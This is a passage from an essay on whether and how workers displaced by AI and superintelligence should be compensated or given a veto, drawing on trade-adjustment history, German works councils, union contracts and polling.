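Compensation offers displaced workers more, but only if it is paid. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a change could count as an improvement if the winners gained enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never paid. In the example with 10 displaced workers, the other 90 citizens could pay them 160 and keep 200, so building passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the 10 receive nothing. An economist can use the test to show that a country would be richer, but a worker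 who received nothing still has good reason to object.

American trade policy shows how far the compensation workers receive can fall short of what could be paid. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to help workers who lost jobs to imports, but they had to prove that a tariff cut was the main reason, and nobody qualified until 1969. Congress later loosened the test. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, estimated the effects of Chinese competition on the areas exposed to it. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 a head, including about 23 cents from Trade Adjustment Assistance.

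If the 90 winners in the example compensated the workers for a tenth of their losses, roughly the proportion in those areas, building would still lose the weighted vote by 17.4 to 17.0.

The programme helped the people who got into it. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants assigned to lenient investigators with those assigned to strict ones, and found that workers who received the programme's retraining earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years. The main failure was that few displaced workers received any help. Congress let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

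Help for workers displaced by AI has started on a small scale. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, has more than $500 million for education and training. Its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. $500 million would come to about $86 for each of the 5.8 million workers in the Apollo estimate, compared with estimated losses of $4,800 a year.

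Money may also be the wrong kind of compensation. Someone who valued being good at a job may not feel compensated by a cheque equal to their old salary. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues for using the gains from AI to create jobs in fields such as caregiving and education instead of relying on cash payments.

The timing of compensation matters even more for superintelligence than it did for trade. Workers can bargain while employers need them, but once a machine does their jobs better, striking gives them no leverage. According to Fung and Gray, the political theorist Thomas Christiano develops Karl Marx's observation that whoever has more at stake in a bargain usually has less power in it. The owners of superintelligence might keep a promise to share the gains, but workers would be wise to get money or company stock before anyone builds it.

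### What earlier groups could refuse

Governments and employers have given affected groups many different kinds of power, and few groups have had a full veto.

| Group | Power over whether the change happens | Power over the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples, under the 2007 UN declaration | Consent for relocation; good-faith talks aimed at consent for projects on their land | A right to redress |
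| Nevada, on nuclear waste | An objection that Congress could override | Little |
| German works councils, on major workplace changes | Consultation | A binding compensation plan |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 contract | None over whether studios use AI at all | Limits on how AI affects writers' work, credit and pay |
| US East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, current contract | A ban on fully automated equipment until 2030 | Job guarantees for partly automated equipment |

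The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets the standard of "free, prior and informed consent". Consent is free if nobody is forced to give it, prior if it comes before the decision, and informed if people know what they are agreeing to. These would be good tests for any public vote on superintelligence. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and governments often read it as a duty to seek agreement, not to obtain it. The case for consent also rests on facts that don't apply to displaced workers. Indigenous peoples governed themselves on their land before the states that now rule them existed, and many have their own institutions that can give or refuse consent.

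Nevada had only a weak veto over the federal plan to bury the nation's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, because Congress could override it with simple majorities. When the governor formally objected in 2002, Congress overrode him within months, by 306 to 117 in the House and 60 to 39 in the Senate. Nevada kept fighting in court and in Congress, and no waste has gone there. The Finnish town of Eurajoki had a veto that nobody could override, and its council accepted a nuclear waste site in 2000. Vetoes over sites can work because a government can ask another town if the first one refuses, but it can't ask a different workforce if its workers refuse.

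German law offers the most useful model. Employees can elect a works council to represent them, and in companies with more than 20 employees, management must consult it about changes that could seriously harm staff, such as closing a department. The council can't stop the change. But if the two sides can't agree on a plan to soften its effects on staff, the council can take the dispute to a board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, which can impose a plan.

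A similar arrangement for superintelligence would let the whole public decide whether to lift the prohibition, while delegates elected by workers negotiated a support plan. If talks failed, arbitrators would set the terms, and the prohibition would stay until the plan was funded. Workers would have real power over compensation, but no group could block the process indefinitely by refusing to agree.

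The American contracts came from unions that could stop work. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023. Under their contract, studios can't require writers to use AI, and they can't treat AI output as source material, which would have lowered writers' pay and credit. Dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in 2024, and their contract runs until September 2030.

These agreements bind only the employers that signed them. A studio can't make a guild member use AI, but a new company with no writers could make AI films and take the studio's audience. German works councils have the same weakness. If a firm loses its customers to an AI company, the firm can owe its staff compensation, but the AI company owes them nothing. Bargaining within a company therefore gives workers little protection against a technology that could replace the whole company.

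### The person who was never hired

If displaced workers are to vote separately, someone has to decide who they are. Recent figures show how hard that would be. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs, and treat AI as only one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom.

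The 1.5 million is the difference between two lines on a graph, so no list of 1.5 million people exists. A 23-year-old who works in a café after 200 failed applications can't know whether AI took the job they would have had. The employer may not know either, if it planned to hire fewer people. A union couldn't enrol this person, because they never joined the profession.

Asking workers directly doesn't settle who has been displaced. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and between 3% and 4% weren't sure. Counting those who weren't sure would more than double the group. The question also didn't cover people who missed out on a job because of AI. About 9% of those surveyed said AI had helped them get a promotion or advance in some other way.

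Official records wouldn't settle who has lost work to AI. According to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), even identifying who is unemployed is surprisingly difficult, and tracing unemployment to AI requires a further step. Employers' explanations are also unreliable. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that some companies that blame AI for layoffs seem to be freeing up cash to invest in it or reversing earlier over-hiring.

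A government could loosen the test and enrol everyone in an exposed occupation, but the group would then include many people who will never lose their jobs and some who expect to profit from AI. A strict test would repeat the early years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, when nobody could prove enough to qualify. A vote on superintelligence would also have to take place before the displacement, so the electorate would be people whom a forecaster expected to lose their jobs. McKinsey's estimate of how many people may need a new occupation runs from 6 million to 16 million, so the choice of forecast could add or remove 10 million voters.

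Officials could draw delegates by lottery from exposed occupations, recent graduates and students, which would be more practical than compiling a full register of affected people. The lottery would give people who were never hired some representation, and no one would have to prove how AI had affected them. The delegates could negotiate credibly about compensation, but giving them a veto would be much riskier because whoever designed the sample could decide the outcome.

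Paying compensation to everyone can avoid the membership problem, because nobody would have to prove they were displaced. A guaranteed income of $20,000 a year for the roughly 265 million adults in the United States would cost about $5.3 trillion a year, or around three-quarters of all federal spending in 2025. An economy with superintelligence might be able to afford that, but today's would struggle.

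### Patients, artists and neighbours

Like displaced workers, people with incurable diseases have a great deal at stake, because they might live if superintelligence arrived in time to find a treatment. If workers should have a veto because they could lose their careers, these patients surely should have one too.

These two vetoes are incompatible. If lifting the prohibition requires the workers' assent and keeping it requires the patients' assent, both groups could refuse and every option would be forbidden, including doing nothing. Deadlock becomes more likely as more groups get vetoes. If four groups each independently reject one of the two options, and are equally likely to reject either, the chance that they all reject the same one and leave the other available is 1 in 8.

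Anyone who wants to give separate assent to people who were never hired will find it hard to leave out patients. A defender of the workers might say that building superintelligence would harm them, whereas a prohibition would only deny patients a benefit they don't yet have. That distinction may work for a translator with a 20-year career, but it excludes a graduate whom nobody hired, who also loses something they never had.

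Young people seem to be the first to lose job opportunities, but they also have the most years in which to benefit from new medicine or suffer from a disaster. Many of those affected are too young to vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose trustees for people who can't represent themselves, and suggest that on major political questions the whole electorate should act as trustee for children, rather than parents getting extra votes. Goodin notes that trustees must know someone's interests and be willing to act on them. A childless 70-year-old investor might neither know what would be good for a ten-year-old's career nor be willing to act on it.

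Artists have a more specific complaint that companies trained AI on their work without asking. Each artist could have a right to withhold their own drawings or novels without deciding whether anyone else may contribute. Companies could also pay artists. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Neither remedy would protect an illustrator from losing work to a system trained on other people's pictures.

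People who live near a proposed data centre can also have a veto over what is built in their own area, and some towns have already voted to use one. When a town refuses, the developer usually builds elsewhere. If every town refused, the result would be a national ban even though nobody had voted for one, but that hasn't happened.

A separate veto works best when a group can refuse for itself without deciding for everyone else. An artist can withhold drawings and a town can withhold land, but a group that vetoed superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. The closest equivalent for workers would be a right to refuse to train or supervise their own replacements. This would preserve some dignity and bargaining power, but it would probably delay their replacement more than prevent it.

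### What unions and voters ask for

American unions have mostly asked for power over how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, wants stronger bargaining rights, training, limits on harmful uses of AI and a role for workers in developing it. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have gone further and backed laws requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. California's legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. These demands would slow or reshape automation, but they don't amount to a claim that displaced workers should decide whether superintelligence is built.

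Voters don't seem to want to stop automation in general either. In The Argument's poll, which Jain and his colleagues discuss, people opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain and his colleagues suggest that voters become more protective once a danger is real, so opposition to bans in other industries may not last if AI spreads to them. Manufacturing may also have a special place in American politics, and factory jobs might have attracted sympathy even without AI.

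Opposition to a ban on automated warehouses counts against the idea that the public already accepts a general right for workers to veto technology that threatens their jobs. It is still compatible with most Americans' opposition to superintelligence.

Compensation looks more popular. In the same poll, Jain and his colleagues found that voters would back guaranteed jobs or a universal basic income if AI did the damage people fear. That support is hypothetical, and The Argument's editor, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that people may have very different sums in mind, such as $15,000 or $50,000 a year. A displaced accountant might consider only the larger sum fair.

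Many people also doubt that the government will act. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll in which two-thirds of adults thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI. These people were especially likely to expect job losses. Raimondo has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the threat to jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Workers who expect the government to break a promise of compensation have good reason to want a veto instead. Putting the money into a fund before anyone lifts the prohibition would probably do more to change their minds than further promises.
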